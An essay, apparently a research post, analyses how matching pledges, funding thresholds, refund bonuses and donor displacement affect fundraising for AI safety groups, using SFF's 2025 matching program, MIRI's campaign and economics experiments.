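In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began offering conditional grants called Matching Pledges. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the program is meant to diversify funding, make recipients more independent and let other donors influence how much each group gets. Applicants who opt in choose a matching rate between 0.25x and 4x, a target for outside donations, a deadline, and how much they want as an ordinary grant before the pledge begins.

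For example, an applicant might ask for the first $35,000 as an ordinary grant and propose to raise $50,000 from others at a match rate of 2x. If SFF's process recommends $100,000, the group gets $35,000 outright and can claim the other $65,000 by raising $32,500. The group sends proof of its donations at the end of each quarter, and SFF checks the donations before the funder pays. Groups can claim part of a pledge, but SFF pays out only if the matching money for a quarter comes to at least $10,000. The minimum matters for very small groups such as Modeling Cooperation, which builds tools for research on AI competition. It had a 1:1 match of up to $26,000 and told donors it needed at least $10,000 to unlock any of it.

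SFF favored applicants who asked for a pledge. Its algorithm estimated the value of each group's grant with and without the outside donations the pledge was expected to bring. Dividing the first estimate by the second gave a "leverage multiplier", which increased the value evaluators had placed on funding the group.

At a rate of 1x, a group must raise $100,000 from other donors to claim a full $100,000 pledge. If every dollar were equally valuable and SFF expected the group to claim the full pledge, the multiplier would be 2. At 4x, the group would need only $25,000 from others, and the multiplier would be 1.25. At 0.25x, it would need $400,000, and the multiplier would be 5. Actual multipliers would usually be lower, because evaluators value each extra dollar less as a group gets more money, and SFF allows for the chance that a group will not claim its full pledge.

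About $9.7 million (28%) of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025 was conditional on matching. This includes $0.88 million that SFF had first awarded as speculation grants. Twenty-two of the 29 pledges had a matching rate of 1x, and five had a lower rate. The groups would have had to raise about $15.4 million from other donors to claim all 29 pledges.

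For a group short of cash, a matching pledge is worth less than an ordinary grant of the same size. Palisade Research (2025), which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, had about seven months of runway in December 2025. SFF had recommended $1.13 million for it, but Palisade had to raise an equal amount to get the money. An ordinary grant would have extended its runway without a second fundraising campaign. Asking for a pledge may still have been sensible if the resulting higher score made the recommendation much larger.

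### What happened at MIRI

The largest pledge went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction and campaigns to stop its development. In its appeal, MIRI (2025) said it expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves and spend about $8 million in 2026. It sought $6 million in its first fundraiser since 2019 because it wanted two years of spending in reserve. SFF's funder would match the first $1.6 million of donations at 1:1, and MIRI told donors that it would receive this money only if they gave an equal amount.

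Donors gave $1,802,437, and MIRI claimed the whole match, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The total claimed by the other 28 groups is unclear. Some had deadlines as late as the end of September 2026, and in early 2026 AI Safety Camp was still appealing for donations to use up its match.

By December 25, MIRI had raised only $514,853, less than a third of what it needed to claim the full match, so a donor could reasonably have believed then that a gift would bring in matching money. Another $1,287,584 then arrived, including $582,427 on the last day of the year. The final total was almost $200,000 above the limit, but it includes some money that arrived after the deadline, which SFF does not count. MIRI's original count in January was just over $1.6 million, so it may have had very little room to lose a gift and still claim the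 full match.

MIRI's donors had good reason to think the match was real, but this does not mean it caused them to give. Under SFF's rules, donations count toward the match even if the donors promised them before the pledge or had never heard of it. MIRI had also just published a bestselling book and had not asked the public for money in six years. The surge at the end of December coincided with both the match deadline and the end of the US tax year, when many people donate anyway.

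### Whether the pledges diversify funding

MIRI estimates that 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new and that these new donors gave about $685,000, or 38% of the donations. SFF hoped to encourage new donors, but some of them may have come because of the book. Others may have moved their giving from another AI safety group, such as Palisade, which would not add donors to the field.

The opera experiment suggests that SFF might attract more outside money by announcing ordinary grants, but it is a poor guide to how much more, because MIRI's average donor gave about $5,000 while the average gift to the opera was around €100. Larger donors may be less sensitive to price, as the contrast with Kyrgyzstan suggests. But people who compare AI safety groups carefully may respond strongly to a match because it changes which group looks like the best use of their money. SFF could test this by choosing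 groups with similar scores and randomly giving some matching pledges and others ordinary grants.

A pledge does have the advantage of forcing the recipient to look for other donors, which a group that already has the money from an announced grant can put off. The opera experiment could not measure this effect because the opera sent the same number of letters in every version.

But recipients can claim a pledge with only a few donors. SFF counts donations from foundations and other large funders toward the match, as long as the money does not come from SFF or SFF's funders. Applicants can exclude a regular large donor from the match, but they do not have to. A group that already expects $400,000 from another foundation could ask for a $100,000 pledge at 0.25x, get a higher score, and claim the full amount without finding any new donors. FAR AI, a research organization, had a pledge of $719,000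 at this rate, which required almost $2.9 million from others. That amount is easier to raise from a few foundations than from hundreds of individuals. SFF could make such pledges more useful by counting only gifts from new donors, or by limiting how much of any one gift it will match.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept the program for its 2026 round, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. By then, MIRI's funding had again become much more concentrated. In January 2026, an anonymous donor offered it $2.9 million, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million. Including the December campaign and its match, MIRI had raised about $16.3 million, 61% of it from Moskovitz.

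## Funding thresholds and refund promises

A funding threshold makes every donor's money, not just a matching donor's, depend on what other people give, because the project goes ahead only if the campaign raises a minimum amount. Many organizers also promise to refund donors if the campaign falls short. Kickstarter, similar crowdfunding websites and Manifund all work this way.

### The threshold game and its two fears

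Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, sets out the game that economists use to study such campaigns. In a simplified version, each person starts with some money, chooses how much to give, and ends up with

money − gift + value of the project, if total gifts reach the threshold

money − gift + refund rate × gift, if they do not

The refund rate is 0 if the organizer keeps the gifts after a failed campaign and 1 if donors get everything back. For example, a project might cost $1,000 and be worth $150 to each of ten people. Someone who gives $100 gains $50 if the campaign succeeds. If it fails, they lose the $100 unless the organizer refunds it.

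People can be put off giving by the fear that their contribution will be wasted, or because they would do better to let others contribute. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates both problems with a town that must build a six-foot dike before a flood. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home loses 100 in wasted effort. If the others do build it, a resident ends up with 950 by staying at home and 900 by helping.

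The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by promising that work will start only if enough people turn up. But each person still does better by leaving the work to others (950) than by helping (900). A refund promise likewise protects donors from paying for a project that never happens, but not from paying for one that would have happened without their money.

The mayor could also announce that work will start only if everyone helps. Nobody can then free ride, because the dike won't be built if anyone stays home. But people who expect even one neighbor to stay home have no reason to help. In a town of 25 people, this game has more than 33 million equilibria, and the town builds the dike in only one of them.

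### Bagnoli and Lipman's result

Bagnoli and Lipman proved in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) that a refund promise can be enough to fund a public good if people may choose how much to give and reason carefully about each other. Suppose a streetlight costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbors. If each expects the other to give nothing, neither gains by paying for the light alone, so both giving nothing is an equilibrium.

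But neither neighbor would sensibly offer more than $60, so each can work out that an offer of $40 or less will never pay for the light. A neighbor who offers $50 loses nothing if the other gives too little, because the organizer refunds the money, and gains $10 if the other also offers $50. Offering nothing never does better and sometimes does worse. Once both neighbors rule out offers of $40 or less, the only equilibria left are those in which they raise exactly $100 and neither pays more than $60.

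The general result is that people fund the project if its combined value to them exceeds its cost, and nobody pays more than the project is worth to them. The argument fails without the refund, because a neighbor who offers $50 could lose the money.

The proof assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else values the project, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. Donors who have to guess may offer less than they could afford, accepting a higher risk that the project fails in order to pay less. Donors to an AI safety group usually do not even know who the other donors are.

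### What happens in the laboratory

In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) tested thresholds on groups of ten Canadian students. Each student received ten tokens per round and decided privately how many to give. If the group reached the threshold, every member earned the same reward. Most groups played 25 rounds.

The table shows the sessions in which students could give any amount, with percentages calculated from the results of each session.

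| Threshold | Rounds that reached it, no refund | Rounds that reached it, refund | Average given in last five rounds, no refund | Average given in last five rounds, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 39% | 41% | 71% of threshold | 97% of threshold |
| 50 tokens | 20% | 38% | 54% | 101% |
| 75 tokens | 8% | 24% | 16% | 96% |

Without a refund, raising the threshold made giving riskier, and most groups eventually gave up. With a refund, groups kept giving close to the required amount at every threshold. The rewards varied between sessions, and only seven groups faced the highest threshold, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. After allowing for the size of the reward, Cadsby and Maynes found that a higher threshold significantly reduced success only when there was no refund.

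Even with a refund, many groups fell just short of the threshold. In one session with a refund, a threshold of 50 and a small reward, groups gave an average of 47.4 tokens but reached the threshold in only 7 of 25 rounds. In two sessions with the same threshold and reward but no refund, groups gave about 11 tokens and never reached it. The refund had removed the fear of wasting tokens, but students kept trying to give a little less than their share.

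An earlier experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) seemed to show that higher thresholds did no harm even without a refund. Cadsby and Maynes attribute the difference to the rewards. A student's net gain from just reaching the threshold there rose from 5.4 tokens at the lowest threshold to 12.4 at the highest, which may have offset the extra risk. With a refund, groups in that experiment did much better at the medium threshold and especially at the highest.

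The size of the reward matters in other experiments too. Croson and Marks (1999), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, combined earlier results with a new experiment, using a measure called the step return:

step return = total value of the project to the group ÷ threshold

People gave more when the step return was higher. In Cadsby and Maynes's sessions with no refund and a threshold of 50, two groups with a step return of 1.5 never reached the threshold, while two groups with a step return of 8 reached it in 9 and 15 of their 25 rounds. A project whose benefits only slightly exceed its cost may therefore fail even though everyone would gain from it.

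Students also did worse when they had to give all ten tokens or none. A fundraiser who divides a target into equal shares would probably do better to suggest giving a full share than to refuse smaller gifts.

### Paying donors if the campaign fails

Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which the organizer of a failed campaign refunds everyone who pledged and also pays them a bonus. His Marginal Revolution blog post *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) describes this as a Kickstarter contract with refund bonuses.

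In the earlier example, ten people each value a project at $150, and the organizer asks each of them for $100. If the campaign fails, everyone who pledged receives $5. The table shows what one person gains, first when the project needs all ten pledges and then when a cheaper project needs only eight.

| Pledges needed | What the other nine people do | Gain from pledging | Gain from not pledging |
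|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All nine pledge | $50 | $0 |
| 10 | Eight or fewer pledge | $5 | $0 |
| 8 | Eight or nine pledge | $50 | $150 |
| 8 | Exactly seven pledge | $50 | $0 |
| 8 | Six or fewer pledge | $5 | $0 |

When the project needs all ten pledges, each person does better by pledging, whatever the others do. Economists call such a choice dominant, which gives the contract its name. Everyone therefore pledges, the campaign succeeds, and the organizer pays no bonus.

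When the project needs only eight of the ten pledges, pledging is no longer always best. Someone who expects eight others to pledge gains $150 by staying out and only $50 by joining. The bonus still prevents a campaign from failing just because everyone expects it to, since a person who expects failure can pledge and collect $5. But two of the ten people can free ride, and those two could be any of 45 possible pairs.

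If the ten people cannot agree on who will stay out, each might pledge at random. In the equilibrium where everyone uses the same odds, each person pledges about 67% of the time and the campaign succeeds about 31% of the time. With a refund but no bonus, the figures are 63% and 22%. The bonus makes success more likely, but it helps much less than when the project needs all ten people to pledge.

Most charities are in the second position because they approach far more people than they need. They also do not know what their project is worth to each donor. Tabarrok considered a case in which the project costs nothing to produce and its value to different people is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A profit-maximizing organizer would then require about half of the people to accept, and the contract would succeed only about half the time.

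A refund bonus can also be too large. According to *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, an experimental paper by Cason and Zubrickas, the total bonus must not exceed the project's net value, which is $500 in the example with ten pledges. If donors could choose their own amounts and the bonus were $60 each, a donor could pledge $99 instead of $100, make the campaign fail, and collect a bonus larger than the $50 they would have gained if it had succeeded.

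### Tests of refund bonuses

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested the idea on a simulated crowdfunding site. Groups of ten students had two minutes to pledge $300 in experimental money. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, from $20 to $100, and everyone could see the pledges as they came in. Some projects offered only a refund, some added a bonus of 20% of each pledge, and some paid that bonus only on pledges from the first minute.

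| If the campaign failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average bonus cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | $86 | none |
| Refund and 20% bonus | 60.5% | $29 | $21 |
| Refund and 20% bonus on early pledges | 67.0% | $50 | $13 |

Both bonuses did better than a plain refund, and that advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two bonuses could be. The early bonus was cheaper and prompted students to pledge sooner. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered. When a bonus was available until the end, many students waited, and some campaigns failed in a last-second rush.

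Students always had two projects to choose from, with different rules, so every project without a bonus competed with one that had a bonus. They were also more likely to make their first pledge to a project with an early bonus. Cason and colleagues controlled for the competing project's features and found that these usually made no significant difference. But the experiment did not test a setting where no project offered a bonus, and part of the benefit could have come from drawing money away from the other project. An AI safety group that offered a bonus might likewise raise more partly by drawing donations away from other groups.

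In a later experiment, a larger project could go ahead only if enough property owners agreed to sell, but those who held out could earn more, as in the example that needs eight pledges out of ten. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had increased sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often groups reached the threshold.

The difficulty for a small charity is paying for the bonus. In the 2021 experiment, a failed campaign with an early bonus owed its donors about 13% of its target on average. On a $300,000 campaign, that would be about $39,000, due just after the group had failed to raise its budget. Organizers in the experiment could recover the cost by setting the target 10% above what the project needed, but only with the early bonus. A charity could instead ask a lead donor to guarantee the bonus. That donor would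 pay nothing if the campaign succeeded, but many donors might prefer to give the money to the charity.

All the projects in the 2021 experiment were also worth more than they cost. Cason and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that offering a bonus could signal quality in real campaigns, because a bonus costs more to organizers whose projects are likely to fail.

### Refunds as a sign of quality

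An ordinary refund promise might also reassure donors about an unfamiliar charity. Donazzan, Erkal and Koh studied this in *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*, working with Life Goes On, a small Australian charity that offered telephone counseling to people affected by serious illness. In 2009 the charity wrote to 24,000 households that had never supported it, asking for money to train volunteers. Each training module cost $2,000, and the charity told households it could run the module only if it raised that amount.

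Some letters promised a refund if the campaign fell short. Others also promised a rebate of any money raised above the target. Half of the letters announced $1,000 of seed money. Each row of the table covers 4,000 letters without seed money and 4,000 with it.

| What the letter promised | Donors, no seed money | Total given, no seed money | Donors, seed money | Total given, seed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
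| Neither | 11 | $327 | 33 | $874 |
| Refund | 14 | $580 | 36 | $1,181 |
| Refund and rebate | 21 | $1,850 | 35 | $1,236 |

The two promises together multiplied donations by more than five when there was no seed money, but made much less difference when there was. Donazzan and colleagues suggest that donors take both seed money and the promises as signs that a charity is reliable, so a charity that has one gains less from adding the other.

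The evidence for this is weak. Five gifts of $150 to $500 made up $1,550 of the $1,850, and the other 16 donors in that group gave $300 in total. Donazzan and colleagues think the large gifts are very unlikely to be outliers, since no other group received a gift above $100. But a result that depends on five people out of 4,000 could easily differ in another mailing. The refund alone had no statistically significant effect on the average gift or, as in the Florida experiment, on the number of donors.

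None of the campaigns reached its threshold, so the refund promise required Life Goes On to return about $4,850 of the roughly $6,050 it had raised. After hearing the result, two donors each offered to give the full threshold amount. News of the failure seems to have persuaded them more than the original letter had.

### Choosing a minimum

On Manifund, a group sets a minimum for its project and usually a higher funding goal. Donors make pledges, and Manifund collects them only if the total reaches the minimum. This is a refund promise without a bonus, and it avoids having to return money. AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers, has set minimums in its own campaigns. A group cannot spend pledges until they are collected, so a three-month campaign is little use to a group with five weeks of runway.

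A minimum should match a real cost. If a course needs $80,000 for its venue and staff, a minimum of $20,000 lets the organizer collect money for a course that may never run, so donors again have reason to fear that their money will be wasted. A minimum that is too high can force a group to refund money it could have used. Suppose a group expects pledges between $60,000 and $140,000, with every amount equally likely. It has a 75% chance of reaching a minimum of $80,000, but only a 25% chance of reaching $120,000. The higher minimum makes sense only if the group cannot do anything useful with less, or if it would persuade donors to give much more.

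A group should not count on a funding threshold to help a project that does not need one. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) found that imposing a threshold on such a project was ineffective at best and often reduced its success. Participants made only one contribution decision, as most donors to a campaign do.

Some groups publish several targets, such as one for a small program and another for a larger one. This gives donors something to fund if the top target is out of reach, but it also weakens their incentive to reach the top. Bagnoli and Lipman give an example with two streetlights. In dollars, the first light costs $100 and is worth $100 to each of two neighbors. The second costs another $130 and is worth $70 to each, so together they should buy both. To raise $230, at least one neighbor must give $115 or more. That neighbor can save $100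 by giving less and lose only the second light, worth $70, because the remaining $130 still pays for the first.

Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to raise money for one light at a time and to stop as soon as a round falls short. A training program could likewise fund its smaller course first and then open a separate campaign for the extra places. But *Voluntary provision of public goods* (Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee, 1992) reports a laboratory test of this kind of game in which groups did not consistently reach the best outcome.

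A group has to be willing to stop if it falls short of whatever minimum it chooses. In the example where the project needs ten pledges of $100, suppose there is no bonus and donors think the organizer might go ahead with nine. If the other nine pledge, the tenth person gains $50 by pledging. By refusing, they gain $150 multiplied by the chance that the organizer waives the minimum, so refusing is the better choice once that chance is above one in three.

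A group that narrowly misses its minimum may still be right to run the program, especially if canceling would waste months of preparation. But its donors will then have good reason to doubt the next minimum. The group can avoid some of this doubt by deciding before the campaign what it could do with less money, and publishing that smaller plan with its own budget. If several large donors might rescue the program after a failed campaign, the group should say that too, because donors who expect a rescue have the same reason to hold back as those who expect the group to waive its minimum.

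## When donors believe their gift decides the outcome

Donors who expect someone else to cover a shortfall doubt that their own gift is pivotal, meaning that the project would not happen, or the matching money would not be given, without it. Gee and Schreck (2016), in *Do Beliefs About Peers Matter for Donation Matching?*, suggest that matches may fail to raise donations in some campaigns because people expect others to use up the matching money.

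### The condition for giving

To study this, Gee and Schreck used a match that pays a fixed bonus if enough people in a small group donate. For example, a matching donor might promise a charity $50 if at least three people in a group of ten give. One person's gift then decides whether the charity gets the bonus only if exactly two of the other nine give, since with fewer the gift isn't enough to reach three, and with more it isn't needed.

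For any threshold T, each person compares two outcomes:

value of giving = V × (chance that at least T − 1 others give) + W − c

value of not giving = V × (chance that at least T others give)

Here V is what the charity's bonus is worth to the person, W is the warm glow from giving, and c is the cost of the gift, all in dollars. The two chances differ only by the case in which exactly T − 1 others give. If p is the chance of that case, the person gives when

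p × V + W > c

A donor who would get $12 of warm glow from a $20 gift, and who values the bonus at $20, will give only if they think their chance of being pivotal is above 40%. A donor who would get more than $20 of warm glow will give regardless of what others do. The model leaves out the good that the gift itself does, and it does not assume that people estimate their chance of being pivotal correctly.

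### Three givers out of ten

In summer 2012, a US education charity working with Gee and Schreck wrote to 2,567 alumni of a program for talented high school students. Some got an ordinary appeal, and others got an offer to match their gifts 1:1, up to a total of $3,000 for a group of 600 alumni. The charity told the rest that they belonged to an anonymous group of ten from their year, and that a donor would add $50 if at least one, two or three of the ten gave any amount. Both kinds of match offered up to $5 per recipient.

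| Offer | Letters | Donors | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1,071 | 17 | 1.6% |
| 1:1 match | 599 | 14 | 2.3% |
| $50 if one gives | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |
| $50 if two give | 298 | 7 | 2.3% |
| $50 if three give | 299 | 11 | 3.7% |

The offer with a threshold of three drew more than twice the response of the ordinary letter, but this result is based on 11 donors and its statistical significance is borderline. It was also the best of four offers, so the result is more likely to be luck. The difference between it and the 1:1 match was not statistically significant.

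The median gift was $100 in every version, so people did not use the rule that any amount counted to give less. The paper reports that the threshold of three raised $11.79 per letter, but its figures for the average gift and the response rate imply $5.83. Either amount is higher than the $4.06 from the ordinary letter, though a few large gifts could account for the difference.

None of the groups that needed two or three donors reached the threshold, so the charity got no bonus from them. The less popular 1:1 match brought in about $2,200 of matching money.

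### The real odds

Suppose each of the other nine people in a group has a 4% chance of giving, slightly above the highest rate in the experiment. The chance that none gives is 0.96⁹, or about 69%. The chance that exactly two give is 36 × 0.04² × 0.96⁷, or about 4%, where 36 is the number of pairs among nine people. The table compares these probabilities with those for alumni who wrongly believe that a quarter of their classmates give.

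| Donors needed | Chance of being pivotal if 4% of others give | Chance of being pivotal if 25% of others give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 23% |
| 3 | 4% | 30% |

The threshold of one did worst among the match offers, even though a donor was actually most likely to be pivotal there. A gift at that threshold brought in an average of about $35 of bonus money, compared with about $2 at a threshold of three. People who greatly overestimated how many others would give could have believed that their gift was more likely to be pivotal at three. But Gee and Schreck did not measure the alumni's beliefs, and the letters could have worked in another way. A charity that asks for three donors out of ten may give the impression that three in ten usually give.

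Gee and Schreck therefore ran a laboratory study with 100 students at Tufts University, in groups of ten. Each student had $16 and could give $5 to an education charity, which would get a $50 bonus if enough of the group gave. Every student made this choice at five thresholds and once with no bonus. They then estimated how many of the others had given in each case and earned more for accurate estimates.

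With no bonus, 24% of students gave. With a bonus, 39% gave when the threshold was one, 50% at three, 43% at five, 45% at seven and 42% at ten. Students were more likely to give when they thought their gift was more likely to decide the outcome. A rise of 10 percentage points in that perceived likelihood went with a rise of about 2 points in giving.

This supports the general idea but does not explain why a threshold of three did better than a threshold of one. The gap was 11 points, and it was still almost 11 after Gee and Schreck controlled for beliefs. Their results imply that students thought they were only about one point more likely to be pivotal at three than at one. Students also judged the real odds poorly. Given how often they actually gave, a student had about a 7% chance of being pivotal at a threshold of three and 26% at five.

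An AI safety training program could try such a bonus with its own alumni, but should choose the threshold from past response rates. If 30% of alumni usually give, a person in a group of ten has a 27% chance of being pivotal at a threshold of three and only 4% at a threshold of one. If 4% usually give, a threshold of three may still attract donors, but only because they overestimate their chance of being pivotal.

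### Giving near the goal

Showing how little a campaign still needs can also make a gift feel decisive. Cryder, Loewenstein and Seltman (2013), in *Goal gradient in helping behavior*, tested this with a disaster relief charity that wrote to 13,500 people who had not given for at least a year. Some letters asked for a piece of equipment without mentioning progress. Others made the same request but said the fund was 10%, 66% or 85% of the way to its goal.

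Mentioning progress made no difference at 10% or 66% of the goal. At 85%, it raised the share who gave from 0.5% to 1.17%, or from about 11 donors to about 26. The average gift did not change. The difference between the effect at 85% and at the other levels was only marginally significant. As in the Florida experiment with seed money, a nearly complete fund also had more support from others, and that support may have influenced people more than the small amount left to raise.

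In another of their studies, 183 adults read about a student who had to sell 100 candy bars for a school team. People were more willing to buy one when the student had two left to sell than when the student had 32. Yet they all knew the student was certain to sell the rest that day, so no purchase could decide the outcome. The buyers' sense of making progress and the satisfaction they expected from it explained the difference.

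Fundraising websites provide far more data, but the data are easier to misread. Cryder and colleagues followed 209 borrowers on Kiva, where people make small loans to strangers. Loans that had raised less than a third of their target gained 6.7% of the target per hour, while those that had raised more than two-thirds gained 12.8%. But visitors could sort the loans by popularity, so the site may have drawn attention to loans that were already filling quickly.

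On DonorsChoose, US teachers ask for classroom supplies and get them only if donors cover the full cost. In *The Value of Completing Crowdfunding Projects*, Wash (2013) found that gifts that completed a project were more than twice as large as others. Wash attributed over $15 million, about 16% of all donations in the period, to people's desire to complete projects. The size difference may be partly because people who planned to give a lot are more likely to cover the remaining cost.

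Tajali and Saboury (2025), in *Why give if others will?*, studied 14.7 million donations on the same site and found signs of free riding before the end. Gifts that did not complete a project were smaller on better-funded projects, by about $13 when a $500 project had already raised an extra $250. Gifts grew as the deadline approached, which suggests that people leave a project to later donors while there is still time. Donors were more likely to pay the whole remaining amount as more money was raised and as time passed.

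Part of the first result follows automatically from leaving out the gifts that complete a project. When a project needs only $30 more, any gift that does not complete it must be below $30, so late gifts look small. The site also sorts projects by urgency, and Tajali and Saboury's control for this covers only 0.08% of donations. The effect of time is more convincing, because it persisted in checks that weakened the effect of money already raised.

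*The Completion Effect in Charitable Crowdfunding* (Argo, Klinowski and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that people like to finish a campaign. It compares two websites. On Benevolent, poor Americans asked for items such as work tools and got nothing if they missed their target. On JustGiving, people in the UK raised money for charities, which kept it even if the fundraiser missed its target.

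On Benevolent, gifts that brought a campaign exactly to its target were $78 larger than other gifts, which averaged $51. On JustGiving they were $12 larger than an average of $38. Donors also ignored the suggested amounts more often when they could finish a campaign. The effect persisted among people who gave several times, so a special type of donor who only completes campaigns cannot explain it. Argo and colleagues looked only at campaigns that succeeded and did not assign targets at random. On JustGiving, the gift that reached the target had no more effect than any other, so donors there must have valued something besides deciding the outcome.

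Morvinski, Lupoli and Amir (2022), in *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns*, found that people give more to a nearly complete campaign when only a few others have contributed. In two laboratory experiments, they traced this partly to donors feeling that each gift makes more progress. A group that needs its last $5,000 might therefore do better to state that amount than to advertise its hundreds of supporters.

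### When another donor would have paid

Even the last gift to a campaign may change little if a foundation would have covered the gap. The donor's money then frees the foundation to spend the same amount elsewhere. Economists call this displacement, and donors in AI safety often call it funging, from "fungible".

For example, a donor might want to give $20,000 to a research group, and think there is a 70% chance that a foundation will otherwise provide the money. The donor considers the foundation's next-best grant half as valuable per dollar. In general,

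value of gift = gift × [(1 − q) × a + q × r]

where q is the chance that the foundation would fill the gap, a is the value of a dollar to the group, and r is the value of a dollar that the foundation spends elsewhere. With a set to 1, the gift is worth $20,000 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or $13,000.

Another group might do only 80% as much good per dollar but have a 10% chance of getting the foundation's money. A gift there is worth $20,000 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5), or $15,400, so the donor should prefer it. The first group becomes the better choice if its chance of foundation support falls below 46%.

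The result also depends on what the donor thinks of the foundation's other grants. If those grants are 95% as good as funding the first group, the gift to that group is worth $19,300 even with a 70% chance that it displaces the foundation's money. Donors therefore have little reason to worry about displacing a large funder's money if they trust its judgment, but a lot of reason if they disagree with its priorities.

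### Waiting for each other

Displacement gives donors a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly in global health, described this problem in 2014 in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. If two donors are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap, each can save money by waiting for the other to do it.

One donor told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted SCI to get $6.3 million in total. If GiveWell counted the donor's money toward that target, it would direct $1 million less to SCI from other people, and the total would stay at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given later, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target of $6.8 million, so half of the gift added to SCI's budget and half displaced other money.

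GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, could support charities that also depended on small donors. It could wait and fill every remaining funding gap, which would fund the charities fully but give other people no reason to contribute. It could match other donations, which would encourage people to give but let small donors determine how much of Good Ventures' money each charity got. Or it could pay a fixed share of each gap and leave the rest.

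GiveWell chose the fixed share. It wanted Good Ventures to cover the most valuable needs in full and about half of the rest, and recommended $44.4 million in total. To keep other donors involved, GiveWell accepted that good programs might go short of money. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that a fair share for a foundation as rich as Good Ventures would be more than 80%, and that small donors had not yet tried to exploit its generosity. Good Ventures dropped the approach in 2016 and began to give according to its own budget.

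### Displacement in AI safety

A small donor can reduce the risk of displacement by choosing work that large funders cannot or will not support. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, from late 2024, recommended looking in the categories that Good Ventures avoided and among new organizations with budgets below $250,000, which a large foundation can easily miss. Much more money has arrived since, so donors need to check whether these gaps remain.

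Some political gifts are especially hard for other donors to replace. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that US law caps direct contributions to a political campaign at $7,000 per donor. One billionaire therefore cannot replace a hundred people who each give the maximum. Money for lobbying is also scarcer than ordinary charitable money, because donors get no tax deduction for it and large funders often avoid political projects.

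Donors can also give before large funders take an interest. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that received its first $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023. SFF gave it $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient Giving gave it $3.5 million in 2025. In 2026, Timaeus joined a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The first grant may have attracted later money instead of displacing it, by giving Timaeus a chance to produce results. But Manifund chose the example from its own successes, and another funder might have backed the group a few months later.

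A group with five weeks of runway may be fairly sure of a grant that will take four months to arrive. A donor who pays its staff until then may eventually displace an equal amount of other funding and still prevent the group from closing.

Manifund complains that funders instead play "funder chicken", each waiting for another to pay. In a discussion of its post, one reader proposed using large funders' grants to repay small funders who gave first. A small fund might give a project $50,000, and if Coefficient Giving later granted $500,000, the project would use $50,000 of it to repay the fund. The project would get the same total but receive some of it sooner, and the small fund could use its money again. The fund would then have more reason to support projects it expected a larger funder to like.

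SFF's speculation grants work on a similar principle. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that coordinates several AI safety funders, has adopted a version of it. According to Manifund, chosen grantmakers can fund a project immediately, and the platform restores their budgets from the first money the project receives in the next round. They still take a risk, because the project may receive nothing in that round.

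### What a fundraiser can honestly say

Most donors to a small group cannot estimate the chance that a foundation would replace their gift. The group usually knows more, including which applications are pending and what its funders did last year. GiveWell held that it should be open about displacement, even though few donors would notice the problem themselves, because it did not want to attract only people who misunderstood what their gifts would do.

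If a training program has $280,000 of the $300,000 it needs and expects a foundation to pay the rest, it should not tell donors that the course depends on them. It could say that it has applied for the last $20,000, and tell donors when it expects an answer and what it will do if the answer is no. If it has to book a venue before the grant arrives, it can ask for help with the booking and explain how it will use the donors' money once it has the grant.

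The program can also ask the foundation to set its contribution before the public campaign begins. Good Ventures did this for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014, announcing its grants before most people made their year-end donations. It could still have reduced its grants the following year in response to what others gave, but GiveWell thought this effect would be weak. If a foundation commits $280,000 and will not add to it, the program can truthfully tell donors that the last $20,000 has to come from someone else.

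## Whether campaigns raise new money, and what repeated appeals do

Even if no foundation would have filled the gap, a successful campaign may add little money to the field. Some donors would have given to the same group a few months later. Others would have given to a similar group instead.

### New money and moved money

Suppose a training program raises an extra $20,000 in June. The table shows what would happen over the rest of the year under each explanation, if nothing else changed.

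| Where the $20,000 came from | The program's later donations | Other charities' donations | All donations that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money donors would have spent or saved | unchanged | unchanged | $20,000 higher |
| Gifts to the program planned for December | $20,000 lower | unchanged | unchanged |
| Gifts planned for other charities | unchanged | $20,000 lower | unchanged |

Economists call the second case time-shifting and the third substitution. The program can look for time-shifting in its own accounts, but it would need other charities' accounts to find substitution.

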